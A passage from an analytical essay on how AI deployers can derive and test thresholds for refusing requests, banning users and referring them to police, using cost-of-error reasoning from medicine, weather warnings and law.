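
| Tier | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury but no death | 9% | 11% |
| One death | 9% | 0% |
| Several deaths | 9% | 0% |
| **Referral with separate tiers** | No | Yes |
| At least an injury | 27% | 11% |
| At least one death | 18% | 0% |
| Several deaths | 9% | 0% |
| **Referral with nested tiers** | Yes | Yes |

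With separate tiers, the deployer refers the man who might punch somebody and overlooks the one with an 18% chance of killing. Splitting cases by type can have the same effect. If separate teams handle school shootings, domestic violence and terrorism, each might estimate a 9% chance that a user will commit its own kind of attack and close the case, so somebody has to estimate the chance of any attack.

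Taggart and Wilke also require that the warning level never falls when likelihood or severity rises. A deployer that suspends users over a likely beating shouldn't do less about an equally likely killing. It might leave a dangerous user's account open to learn more, but the grid doesn't account for the value of waiting for evidence, so the deployer would need a separate argument for doing so.

They add that the lowest row must never trigger a warning. The UK Met Office's published grid has yellow cells in its bottom row, which covers any chance below 20%. Taken literally, the grid would keep the country under a permanent warning, but in practice forecasters need some positive sign of danger before they issue one. A policy of "zero tolerance" for violence needs a similar unwritten exception.

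These rules allow the threshold to fall as the event becomes more severe. In another of their examples, a flood service for an imaginary town issues a yellow warning when the river has a 50% chance of passing 3 metres, an orange warning at 25% for 4 metres and a red warning at 20% for 6 metres. The red warning has the lowest threshold because a missed flood is worse, relative to a false alarm, when the water is higher. A deployer could likewise require less certainty to act on a possible massacre than on a possible fight.

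### Two ways to treat imminence

A deployer can write a time limit into the event, such as "an attack within seven days", or keep the event fixed and let the threshold depend on how soon it would happen. Taggart and Wilke keep the event fixed and use separate warning grids for long, middle and short range. The same severity and likelihood must give an equal or stronger warning as the hazard approaches. In their example of Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023, the long-range grid produced nothing stronger than yellow warnings two days before the heavy rain. The grids for the day before and the day itself produced orange and red warnings as well.

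This works for weather because forecasters know roughly when the rain would fall. A reviewer reading chats seldom knows when a user would act, or whether he has decided to. For most cases of suspected violence, it is therefore more practical to define the event with a time limit, but a short limit can miss a serious risk. The user discussed earlier has a 26% chance of attacking in the coming year and about 0.5% in any given week. If the deployer reassesses him every week and considers only the next seven days, it will never refer him.

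A deployer can avoid this by using two time limits. It might refer users at a 10% chance of an attack within 30 days or a 25% chance within a year. This user has roughly a 2% chance of attacking within 30 days, so he would qualify only under the one-year limit. Setting a lower threshold for the shorter period also fits the rule that a response shouldn't weaken as the hazard approaches. But the deployer could no longer claim that it refers only imminent risks.

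OpenAI's practice may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. Rijo describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt. Two months is a long time for an imminent threat, although the danger may have seemed to grow just before OpenAI acted. The company hasn't disclosed how many of its referrals involved threats to specific people and how many involved broader plots, so outsiders can't tell how typical this case is.

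### What a grid can hide

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematical properties of risk matrices and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers examined in one review had inconsistently coloured grids, with some red cells representing less risk than yellow ones.

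Even with nested tiers, a deployer can act against one user and ignore another whose expected death toll is higher. Suppose it does nothing below 10%. One user has a 9% chance of carrying out an attack that kills ten people, and another has an 11% chance of killing one person. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first and 0.11 for the second, yet under the grid the deployer acts only against the second. Nested tiers don't help, because the first user's chance of killing at least one person is also 9%. The rule against falling levels doesn't help either, because his attack would be more severe but is less likely.

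Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common. Misuse fits it, since insults and spam arrive constantly and massacres are extremely rare. A matrix row for every probability below 10% would group a 9% chance of a massacre with a one-in-a-million chance, although the first is 90,000 times as likely. But Anthropic thinks even a one-in-a-million chance can justify a refusal if the harm would be bad enough.

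Cox's criticism is a good reason not to copy a standard five-by-five grid, but it applies less to a grid with a separate threshold for each tier, like the flood service's. A deployer could refer users at a 10% chance of at least one death and a 1% chance of several, which would catch the user who might kill ten. People could still interpret the categories differently and reach opposite ratings of the same risk, as Cox complains. Changing the thresholds would not fix that, so the deployer has to define its events more clearly.

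### Writing an event definition

Taggart and Wilke offer a useful model: a rule to warn of damaging winds if, and only if, the chance of a gust above 90 km/h is at least 10%. The event and the threshold are separate, and anyone with an anemometer can check whether the event happened. A deployer can aim for something similar:

1. Name who does what, and the least serious outcome that counts. "This user physically injures another person" is better than "harm occurs". If there are several tiers, define each as "at least" a certain outcome.
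2. Give the time limit in days, counted from the review.
3. State what the reviewer should assume about the deployer's own response. An estimate of further misuse should assume that the account stays open, and an estimate of an attack should assume that nobody alerts the police. Otherwise a reviewer who expects a referral to work will give a low probability, which then becomes a reason not to refer.
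4. Move the evidence elsewhere. A named victim or a recent gun purchase belongs on a list of things to look for.
5. Remove words such as "credible", "risk" and "threat", which already contain a judgement of probability. A reviewer who has to estimate the chance of a credible risk is estimating the probability of a probability.
6. Decide what would count as finding out later that the event happened, such as an arrest or a court record. The deployer will need this when it scores its reviewers' estimates.

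For a referral, the event might be written as "This user will physically injure another person within 30 days if nobody alerts the police." The threshold goes in a separate sentence that uses "if and only if", which also removes the doubt about whether OpenAI's "when" means "only when".

Two reviewers should then apply the draft separately to the same old cases. If their figures differ widely, the deployer should ask each reviewer what mildest outcome they counted. If one included a shove and the other only injuries that need hospital treatment, the definition needs rewriting. If both had the same outcome in mind, they disagree about the user, and rewording the definition won't resolve the disagreement.

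## Deriving each threshold from the costs of error

After defining the event, a deployer has to choose the number in the threshold sentence. It can derive that number by judging how much harm the step does to someone who is no danger and how much harm it prevents when the danger is real.

### A single step

Suppose a deployer is choosing between referring a user to the police and doing nothing. Let p be the probability of an attack within 30 days if nobody alerts the police. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and b the benefit of referral, both in the same units.

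If the user was never going to attack, referring him adds c units of harm. The probability of that is 1 − p. If he was going to attack, referring him removes b units, and the probability of that is p. On average, then, a referral adds (1 − p)c and removes pb, so it is worth making when

pb > (1 − p)c.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)b gives p/(1 − p) > c/b. The left side is the odds of an attack, so the deployer should refer the user when those odds exceed c/b. To get a probability instead, multiply out the first inequality as pb > c − pc, move the terms in p to one side, and divide by c + b. The action threshold is

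t = c/(c + b).

At exactly t, referring and doing nothing are equally good. If a false alarm does as much harm as a warranted referral prevents, t is 50%.

In an invented example, an attack does 1,000,000 units of harm, a referral prevents 30% of that on average, and a wrongful referral does 5,000 units of harm. Then b is 300,000, c is 5,000, and the threshold t is 5,000/305,000, or about 1.6%. Many people would find that surprisingly low for calling the police. It is low because the example makes an attack 200 times as harmful as a wrongful referral, and anyone who rejects the threshold has to reject one of the three figures.

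The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the formula in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out their reasoning. The benefit B is the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm H is the difference it makes to one who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Multiplying top and bottom by H gives the equivalent H/(H + B).

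The cost-loss model used in weather forecasting expresses the same threshold in a different form. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) uses this model to interpret its scores. In the model, someone can pay C for protection against an event, and loses L if it happens while he is unprotected. He should pay when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. He pays C whether or not the event happens, so protection saves him only L − C when it does. Substituting c = C and b = L − C into the formula gives C/L.

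In both versions, the benefit is smaller than the full harm of the event. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimate that 95% of patients whose ovarian cancer is missed die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is treated and 5% of healthy women who have an unnecessary operation. The benefit of treatment is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold for operating is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A deployer also has to subtract the harm that would remain after a referral, because the police will not stop every attacker it reports.

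### What the threshold leaves out

The formula doesn't include the base rate. Wynants and colleagues point out that when the estimates are perfectly calibrated, the threshold depends only on costs and benefits. The rarity of attacks has already lowered the probability estimate for every user. If the company also demanded a higher probability before calling the police because attacks are rare, it would count their rarity twice. Rarity is some reason to raise the threshold only if the estimates are badly calibrated, and then it is better to correct the estimates.

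A threshold also implies a ratio of costs even when nobody has considered them. Statisticians often pick the threshold that produces the fewest errors in their data, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the ovarian cancer data, that threshold was 31%. It spared 85% of the healthy women, compared with 61% at the 6% threshold, but it caught only 88% of the cancers instead of 98%, an exchange few patients would accept if someone explained it to them.

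Performance targets can have a similar effect. Taggart and colleagues describe a target at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology under which forecasters should warn of at least 70% of fire weather events, and no more than 40% of their warnings should be false. Late in the year, a forecaster who has comfortably met the 70% requirement but is over the 40% limit does best to warn only when an event is almost certain. If a deployer set its reviewers such targets, its referral threshold could shift during the year depending on their results so far.

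### Counting the chance of harm twice

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against an easy mistake when the harm is part of the event's definition. Their example is a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who had already had a clot. Without the drug, 7.1% had another. The drug cut that risk by 81.2% but caused major bleeding in 4.8% of patients. If a clot and a major bleed are equally bad, when should a doctor prescribe the drug?

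One calculation multiplies the 7.1% chance of another clot by the 81.2% reduction in clots to get the benefit of treatment, then divides the 4.8% bleeding risk by that benefit to get a threshold of 83%. If "disease" means another clot, doctors would have to be 83% sure that a patient will have one, and they would treat almost nobody. This wrongly counts the chance of another clot twice, once in the probability that the doctor estimates and once in the benefit. The paper's solution is to treat the underlying condition as certain and find how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. That threshold is the bleeding risk divided by the reduction in clots, 4.8%/81.2%, or 5.9%.

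The threshold also depends on how bad patients consider a bleed compared with a clot. Most consider a bleed about three quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%.

A deployer can make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer notes that only 2% of the users she finds alarming go on to attack anyone, and reasons that referring such a user prevents, on average, only 2% of 300,000 units, or 6,000. With a false alarm at 5,000 units, her threshold is 5,000/11,000, or 45%. Her estimate of the probability that a particular user will attack is far lower than this, so she never refers anyone. The 2% belongs only in her probability estimate. She should calculate the benefit as if the attack were certain to happen without a referral, which brings the threshold back to 1.6%.

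### Several steps

With a whole ladder, c and b measure what each step adds to the milder step before it.

This illustrative example keeps the invented attack of 1,000,000 units and adds two milder steps. It assumes that a deployer that bans a user also refuses his request, and that one that refers him also bans him and refuses his request. The totals compare each step with doing nothing, and the extra amounts compare each step with the one before it.

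| Step | Total harm if he is no danger | Total harm prevented if he is | Extra cost c | Extra benefit b | Threshold c/(c + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 10,000 (1%) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Ban | 100 | 20,000 (2%) | 99 | 10,000 | 0.98% |
| Refer | 5,000 | 300,000 (30%) | 4,900 | 280,000 | 1.72% |

The referral threshold has risen slightly, from 1.6% to 1.72%, because a referral now has to improve on a ban. The choice of comparison matters more for the ban. A deployer that compared banning with doing nothing would use the totals, 100 and 20,000, and ban from about 0.5%. But refusing alone is better than banning below 0.98%, so between those two thresholds the deployer would close accounts for too little gain.

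We can check the thresholds by calculating the expected loss of each response, which is the harm it leads to on average. Refusing a harmless user leads to a loss of 1 unit, and refusing a dangerous user leads to a loss of 990,000. The expected loss of a refusal is the sum of these two losses, each multiplied by the probability of that kind of user. For each probability that the user is dangerous, the lowest expected loss is in bold.

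| Response | Expected loss | p = 0.005% | p = 0.5% | p = 1.5% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000,000p | **50** | 5,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Refuse | (1 − p) + 990,000p | 50.5 | **4,951** | 14,851 | 29,701 |
| Ban | 100(1 − p) + 980,000p | 149 | 4,999.5 | **14,798.5** | 29,497 |
| Refer | 5,000(1 − p) + 700,000p | 5,035 | 8,475 | 15,425 | **25,850** |

Plotted against p, each of these expressions is a straight line. The line for a harsher response starts higher, because it does more harm to harmless users, and climbs more slowly. The best response at any probability is the one with the lowest line, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which a different line becomes the lowest.

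The ban-only range in this example is narrow, from 0.98% to 1.72%. It widens quickly if police visits are more harmful than the example assumes. If a wrongful referral did 50,000 units of harm in total instead of 5,000, the referral threshold would rise to about 15% and the ban threshold would not change. To justify the 60% referral threshold used in earlier examples, the extra harm from a wrongful referral would have to be 420,000 units, or 42% of the harm of an attack.

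Making the attack ten times as harmful, with the same percentages prevented, would lower all three thresholds to about a tenth of their values. But multiplying every cost in the example by ten would leave the thresholds unchanged. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that rescaling all the costs by the same factor never changes the best decision, so the costs need not be measured in money or lives.

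Medicine has a similar ladder. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended their model to a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. They derived two thresholds, and the doctor should order the test only when the probability of disease lies between them. A deployer's in-depth investigation resembles the test more than a ban does, because its purpose is to improve the probability estimate.

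Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derived thresholds from costs for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The robot can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Derner set these costs, and describes them as a preference rather than an estimate:

| Response | Instruction is clear | Instruction is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, asking costs 1 unit more than carrying out a clear instruction and saves 18 on an unsafe one. The robot should therefore ask once the chance that the instruction is unsafe exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. Refusing costs 3 units more than asking when the instruction is clear and saves 2 when it is unsafe, so the robot should refuse once that chance exceeds 3/5, or 60%. If the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction rose from 20 to 100, the threshold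 for asking would fall to about 1%, but the threshold for refusing would not change, because neither asking nor refusing carries out the instruction straight away.

Derner tested this rule with three small language models supplying the probabilities. Its average loss per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling the model the loss for each kind of error and asking it to choose the action with the lowest loss. The comparison favours Derner's method somewhat, because it had learned from 432 labelled instructions and the prompts had not. Still, the result suggests that telling a model the losses may not be enough for a deployer that wants it to refuse at a particular threshold.

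### A step with no use

Now suppose that banned users often open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, so that a ban prevents only 1.5% of an attack's harm instead of 2%. Everything else stays the same. The ban now prevents 15,000 units, only 5,000 more than a refusal, and its threshold rises to 99/5,099, or 1.94%. A referral now improves on a ban by more, so its threshold falls to 4,900/289,900, or 1.69%.

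The ban threshold is now above the referral threshold. The expected losses near these values lead to a different policy from the one a deployer might infer by reading each threshold separately, which is to refer users at 1.69% and ban them at 1.94%.

| Response | p = 1.5% | p = 1.7% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | **14,851** | 16,831 | 19,801 |
| Ban | 14,873.5 | 16,843 | 19,798 |
| Refer | 15,425 | **16,815** | **18,900** |

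Banning alone is never the best response, because refusing is better than banning when the probability that the user is dangerous is below 1.94%, and referring is better than banning when it is above 1.69%. The deployer should therefore skip the ban and go straight from refusing to referring. Compared with a refusal, a referral costs 4,999 units more if the user is harmless and prevents 290,000 more if he is dangerous, so the threshold between them is about 1.69%.

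In any ladder of enforcement steps, if one step's threshold is at or above the next step's, then at every probability either the milder or the harsher neighbouring step does at least as well. Every step therefore has a use only if the thresholds rise from each step to the next.

A useless step can be hard to spot from the costs alone. Under Elkan's test, a decision-maker never needs an option that costs at least as much as another in every possible situation. For Derner's robot, asking about an instruction that is certainly safe and possible costs less than refusing it, whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous, so the robot should never refuse such an instruction. Elkan's test does not eliminate the weak ban, which is better than a refusal against a dangerous user and better than a referral against a harmless one. The weak ban is still useless because no probability of danger makes it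 better than both at once.

With these figures, banning would become worthwhile as a separate step if it prevented more than about 1.57% of the harm, perhaps because the deployer got better at finding second accounts. It would also become worthwhile if a wrongful ban did less than about 87 units of harm in total instead of 100, perhaps because appeals were faster. Since such small changes could make a ban worthwhile, a deployer whose figures are rough estimates can't be confident that a ban is useless. It may also want to ban users to stop spam or fraud, which this calculation ignores because it considers only attacks.

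### Why some costs justify any rising thresholds

This section has so far derived thresholds from costs, but an outsider has to start with the thresholds and ask whether any costs would justify them. Some costs always will if all the thresholds apply to the probability of the same event and rise from step to step.

Suppose a ladder has n steps above doing nothing, with thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, all greater than 0 and less than 1. Give every step an extra benefit of 1, and give step k an extra false-alarm cost of

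cₖ = tₖ/(1 − tₖ).

These costs are positive, and the proof that they make the thresholds optimal has three parts:

1. Going from step k − 1 to step k changes the expected loss by (1 − p)cₖ − p. This is negative, so the move is worth making, exactly when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed cₖ. Since cₖ is tₖ expressed as odds, that happens exactly when p exceeds tₖ.
2. Take any user whose probability lies between tₘ and the next threshold. Because the thresholds rise, his probability is above all of the first m thresholds and below all the others.
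3. Going up the ladder one step at a time therefore lowers the expected loss at each of the first m moves and raises it at every later one. The loss is lowest at step m, which is the step that the deployer's thresholds prescribe.

The same argument covers users below the first threshold, for whom every move to a harsher step raises the loss, and users above the last, for whom every such move lowers it. At a threshold, the two neighbouring steps produce the same loss.

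Suppose a deployer refuses when the probability of misuse reaches 1%, bans at 10% and refers at 60%. If wrongly failing to take each action is a loss of 1, these thresholds imply losses of about 0.01, 0.11 and 1.5 from wrongly refusing, banning and referring. For a user with a 30% probability of misuse, refusing changes the expected loss by −0.29, banning by a further −0.22, and referring by a further +0.75. Banning without referring therefore minimizes expected loss, as the thresholds prescribe.

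The second part of the proof fails if the thresholds don't rise. In the example of the weak ban, a user at 1.8% was above the referral threshold and below the ban threshold. The loss for that user rose from refusal to ban and then fell from ban to referral, so the deployer could not find the best step by stopping at the first move that raised the loss.

The proof works with any positive benefits, as long as each cost is the benefit multiplied by tₖ/(1 − tₖ), so it doesn't depend on the implausible assumption that a refusal prevents as much harm as a referral. With the running example's benefits of 10,000, 10,000 and 280,000, the same thresholds need extra costs of about 101, 1,111 and 420,000. A critic could find the last cost outrageous, but it is consistent with the other two.

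Karlin and Rubin (1956) worked in the opposite direction, from losses to rules. In *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, they studied decisions based on a single observation, such as a classifier's score, where a higher value is always stronger evidence of a higher state of the world. They proved that, with a finite number of ordered actions and suitable losses, rules under which the action never falls as the observation rises are "essentially complete". This means that for any other rule, one of these rules does at least as well in every state, as Quah and Strulovici explain in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*.

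The main condition on the losses is that the best action gets harsher as the user gets more dangerous. An enforcement ladder meets this condition when every step has a positive cost and a positive benefit, since doing nothing is best for a harmless user and the harshest step prevents the most harm from a dangerous one. Suppose a deployer bans users with a score of 70 but only warns those with a score of 90. If higher scores are stronger evidence of danger, it could switch to a rule whose penalties rise with the score and do no worse with either kind of user, without turning the scores into probabilities. Quah and Strulovici note that someone who wants only to limit the worst possible outcome can also find a suitable rule of this kind.

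The condition on the evidence can fail, because a higher score doesn't always mean a higher probability of an attack. If a classifier scores messages by how violent they are, the highest scores might go mostly to novelists, and middling scores to people with real grudges. A deployer would then have good reason to respond more mildly to a score of 90 than to a score of 70. It could still set higher thresholds for harsher responses if it expressed them as probabilities of an attack, because the novelists' probability would be low.

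### What an accuser has to show

The proof gives error costs that would justify any given gap between a ban threshold and a higher referral threshold, however wide, so the gap alone doesn't show that a deployer is incoherent.

The accuser might instead ask the company to defend the ratio of harm to benefit that each threshold implies. This method is limited because, as Elkan makes clear, harms and benefits affect a choice between two options only through the threshold. A 10% ban threshold fits a wrongful ban that does 1 unit of harm and a warranted ban that prevents 9, but it fits equally well if the figures are 1,000 and 9,000.

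A company can set a higher threshold for one step without considering mistakes at that step more harmful. If a mistaken ban does 100 units of harm and a correct one does 900 units of good, the threshold for a ban is 10%. If also referring the user to the police adds 60 units of harm when mistaken and 40 units of good when correct, the threshold for a referral is 60%. This company would be reluctant to call the police mainly because it expects them to achieve little, so its higher threshold wouldn't mean that it cares more about users' privacy than about victims. Better evidence on what the police do with referrals might change its mind.

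Showing that a company's thresholds are incoherent requires a fact that limits which harms, benefits or probabilities could justify them. Knowing only the benefits of warranted action is not enough, because some estimate of the harm from wrongful action will still fit the thresholds. Knowing only the harm is not enough for the same reason. A limit on the ratio of harm to benefit can be enough. If a company has said that a wrongful referral does at most a tenth of the harm that a warranted one prevents, the highest referral threshold consistent with that statement is 1/11, or about 9%, so the company could not also defend a threshold of 60% for the same event.

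## Testing which combinations of thresholds cannot all be right

The extra fact a critic needs to show that the refusal, ban and referral thresholds are inconsistent depends on what looks wrong with them. The problem could be their order, the distance between them, how they differ between kinds of harm, or the estimates made by two deciders who handled the same user.

### A harsher step at a lower risk

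Suppose a deployer refers one user to the police at a 10% chance of an attack within 30 days, but bans another without a referral at a 20% chance. Let b be the harm that a referral prevents beyond what a ban prevents, and c the extra harm it does to a harmless user. Referring at 10% was right only if 0.1b was at least 0.9c, so b must be at least 9 times c. Not referring at 20% was right only if 0.2b was at most 0.8c, so b must be at most 4 times c. No positive values of b and c meet both conditions, so at least one of the decisions was wrong. This follows only if both decisions concern the same event and b and c are the same for both users.

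This method of inferring from someone's decisions how they weigh the two kinds of error is called inverse decision theory, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) applies it. Borderline cases reveal the most, since a deployer that refers someone at 99% probability and ignores someone at 0.01% could have almost any threshold in between.

Published thresholds in the wrong order are weaker evidence of a mistake than decisions in the wrong order. If every referral includes a ban, a policy that sets the referral threshold at 5% and the ban threshold at 20% makes the separate ban useless, like the weak ban in the running example, but every user still gets a response that the costs could justify. The same thing can happen with Derner's robot. One of the cost tables in Derner's sensitivity analysis triples the cost of asking. If the only doubt is whether the instruction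 is clear or unsafe, the threshold for asking becomes 3/17 (about 18%) and the threshold for refusing becomes 1/7 (about 14%), so the robot should never ask.

A deployer can also say that it doesn't automatically ban the users it refers to the police. The police might want a suspect's account left open to see what he writes next, or a ban might do almost nothing against a man who already has a knife and his target's address. In that case, banning and referring are separate choices with their own downsides, and either threshold can be the higher one.

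OpenAI's penalties for misuse involving child sexual abuse material are compatible because they apply to different events. EconoTimes reported that a user who asks for such material may get only a warning. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes banning and reporting accounts when apparent abuse material is involved. US law requires a report when a user has the material, but not when a user only asks for it.

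A deployer that has none of these explanations can raise its referral threshold, lower its ban threshold or stop using bans as a separate step. Swapping the two numbers would correct their order, but both could still be wrong.

### Thresholds that are far apart

Rising thresholds can still be surprisingly far apart. Their distance can be measured by converting both to odds and dividing the higher by the lower. Banning at 10% and referring at 90% means odds of 0.11 and 9, a ratio of 81. Both thresholds can be right only if a mistaken referral does 81 times as much harm as a mistaken ban, relative to the harm each prevents when warranted. In the running example, with thresholds of 0.98% and 1.72%, the ratio was about 1.8.

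This ratio doesn't depend on how bad an attack is, because both steps prevent a share of the same harm. A company and a critic who disagree about how a killing compares with a wrongful arrest can still agree on the ratio. It depends on only two comparisons, each using the extra harm or benefit over the next milder step:

| Case | Harm of a wrongful referral ÷ harm of a wrongful ban | Harm a referral prevents ÷ harm a ban prevents | Ratio of odds |
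|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 49.5 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Wrongful referrals are more harmful | 2,268 | 28 | 81 |
| Warranted referrals prevent less | 49.5 | 0.61 | 81 |
| Bans already prevent most of the harm | 2.025 | 0.025 | 81 |

In the second row, a company would have to consider one wrongful police report as bad as more than 2,000 wrongful bans. In the third, it would have to believe that the police add less protection than closing the account did.

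The last row is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a malware author depends on the model, closing his account might prevent 80% of the harm, and telling the police might prevent only another 2%. A wrongful referral then needs to be only about twice as harmful as a wrongful ban. Derner's robot has a ratio of 27 for a similar reason, because asking already avoids most of the loss from an unsafe instruction. This explanation fits shootings poorly because a gunman can carry out an attack without a chatbot.

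The 90% threshold is also hard to justify on its own. It implies that a wrongful referral does nine times as much harm as a warranted one prevents. In the running example, a warranted referral prevents 280,000 units of harm, so a wrongful one would have to do 2.52 million units, about as much as two and a half attacks.

A company might reply that referrals also harm people it never reports. Cheon and colleagues point out that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and they suggest that users who fear a referral may say less to a chatbot, even when they need help. A warranted referral could frighten users just as much as a mistaken one, so this harm has to be added to c and subtracted from b. With the running example's other figures, the harm would have to reach about 250,000 units per referral to justify the 90%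 threshold, which is equivalent to every four referrals causing roughly one attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A company could consistently hold this position, though I doubt that any would say so.

Another reply is that the company may investigate users between 10% and 90% further, and that 90% may be the point at which it refers someone without waiting for the result. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* gives this reply some support, arguing that the standard medical model recommends testing too rarely because it treats a test's cut-off as fixed, when doctors could adjust it to how likely the disease was before the test. A deployer that can adjust its investigations in the same way may find them worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities than the simple formula gives.

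Criminal law gives a rough sense of scale. In a survey of 124 judges, reported in *Legal standards by the numbers*, the average figure was 42.1% for reasonable suspicion, which lets American police stop someone briefly, and 90.1% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The odds at the second figure are about 12.5 times the odds at the first. The company's ratio between a ban and a police report is more than six times as large. The judges varied widely on reasonable suspicion, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points, but even a judge one standard deviation below the average, at about 20%, would have a ratio of only about 37, still below the company's. The comparison doesn't refute the company's thresholds, because courts judge past acts and a conviction has purposes other than preventing an attack. But it shows that the company requires about as much certainty to report someone to the police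 as judges require to convict.

The law also has an example of a threshold that matches how bad each error is judged to be. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) observe that courts refuse to define reasonable doubt but readily quote the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold for convicting is 10/11, or 91%, which is almost exactly what the judges gave.

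A wide gap between the ban and referral thresholds becomes a contradiction when the company has accepted a limit on how much worse a wrongful referral is than a wrongful ban. Suppose it has told a parliamentary committee that a wrongful referral is at most 50 times as bad, and that a warranted referral prevents at least as much extra harm as a warranted ban. The odds at the referral threshold can then be at most 50 times the odds at the ban threshold, but thresholds of 90% and 10% give a ratio of 81. The company could fix this by lowering the referral threshold to about 85% or raising the ban threshold to about 15%. If it also accepted that a warranted referral prevents 28 times as much extra harm as a warranted ban, as in the running example, and kept the ban threshold at 10%, the referral threshold could be at most about 17%.

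### Two kinds of harm

Companies rightly set different thresholds for different kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the severity of a violation, legal requirements and past violations among the factors the company considers when choosing an enforcement action. An outsider can check whether severity counts equally in decisions about refusals, bans and referrals.

Suppose a deployer has these thresholds, with the odds in brackets:

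| Step | Biological misuse | Fraud | Fraud odds ÷ biological odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1% (0.0101) | 50% (1) | 99 |
| Refer | 60% (1.5) | 80% (4) | 2.7 |

Each column rises, so each is coherent by itself. To compare them, the outsider has to assume that false alarms are equally bad for both harms, so that a wrongful ban or referral over biology is as bad as one over fraud. The outsider also has to assume that each step is equally effective against both, so that if a ban prevents 20% of the harm from fraud, it also prevents 20% of the harm from biological misuse. The only remaining reason for a lower biological threshold is that biological misuse is worse, and the last column shows how much worse. The deployer's ban thresholds imply that it is 99 times as bad as fraud and its referral thresholds imply that it is 2.7 times as bad, which can't both be true.

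Under these assumptions, any three of the thresholds determine the fourth, so the deployer can repair an inconsistent set by recalculating one of them. If it keeps both ban thresholds and the 80% threshold for referring fraudsters, it should refer biological misuse at a probability of about 3.9% (odds of 4/99). If it would rather keep both referral thresholds and the ban threshold for biological misuse, it should ban fraudsters at about 2.6%. Most companies would dislike both results and re-examine the assumptions.

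To keep its original thresholds, the deployer has to explain a factor of 37, which is 99 divided by 2.7. A difference in the harm done by false alarms could explain all of it. A wrongful referral might lead to an armed raid if the suspicion is a bioweapon, and to a letter from a bank if it is fraud. The thresholds are coherent if the raid is 37 times as harmful as the letter and wrongful bans are equally harmful in both cases.

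Differences in how much harm each step prevents could also explain the thresholds. Suppose a ban prevents 75% of the harm from biological misuse, because few other models are as useful, but only 10% of the harm from fraud, because fraudsters move to another chatbot. Suppose a referral prevents a further 10% for biology and a further 50% for fraud, because the police can freeze a fraudster's accounts. Then both thresholds imply that biological misuse is about 13 times as bad as fraud. They are consistent, though anyone worried about pandemics will find 13 far too low.

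More realistic assumptions can make the deployer's thresholds harder to reconcile. For example, a wrongly banned vaccine researcher may lose more than a wrongly banned customer asking about invoices. If the researcher loses five times as much, the ban thresholds imply that biological misuse is 495 times as bad as fraud, which widens the mismatch with the referral thresholds.

Taggart and Wilke's imaginary flood service shows how much false alarms can matter. Its warning thresholds are 50% at 3 metres, 25% at 4 metres and 20% at 6 metres, because residents consider a missed flood as bad as a false alarm at 3 metres, three times as bad at 4 metres and four times as bad at 6 metres. If all false alarms were equally bad, a missed 6-metre flood would be four times as bad as a missed 3-metre one. But a false alarm leads to some needless detour signs at 3 metres and a needless evacuation at 6 metres.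 The residents therefore give the three warning decisions weights of 1, 3 and 10. With those weights, a false alarm at 6 metres counts four times as much as one at 3 metres, and a missed 6-metre flood counts 16 times as much as a missed 3-metre one.

OpenAI's referral thresholds for self-harm and for threats to others would fail this test if its assumptions held. Cheon and colleagues note that in August 2025 the company stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, while it did refer imminent threats to others. If referrals were equally effective and equally harmful in both cases, OpenAI would be treating a suicide as no harm. The obvious explanation is that the effects of a referral differ between the two cases. Cheon and colleagues cite research that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. If a police visit makes things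 worse even for someone who really is suicidal, a referral isn't justified however likely it is that the user is at risk.

### Two deciders and one user

Suppose a classifier estimates a 70% chance that a user will carry out an attack and suspends his account. A reviewer then reads the same messages, estimates the chance at 5%, and decides against calling the police. These estimates contradict each other just as the manager's 30% and 2% do, except that they come from two sources instead of one.

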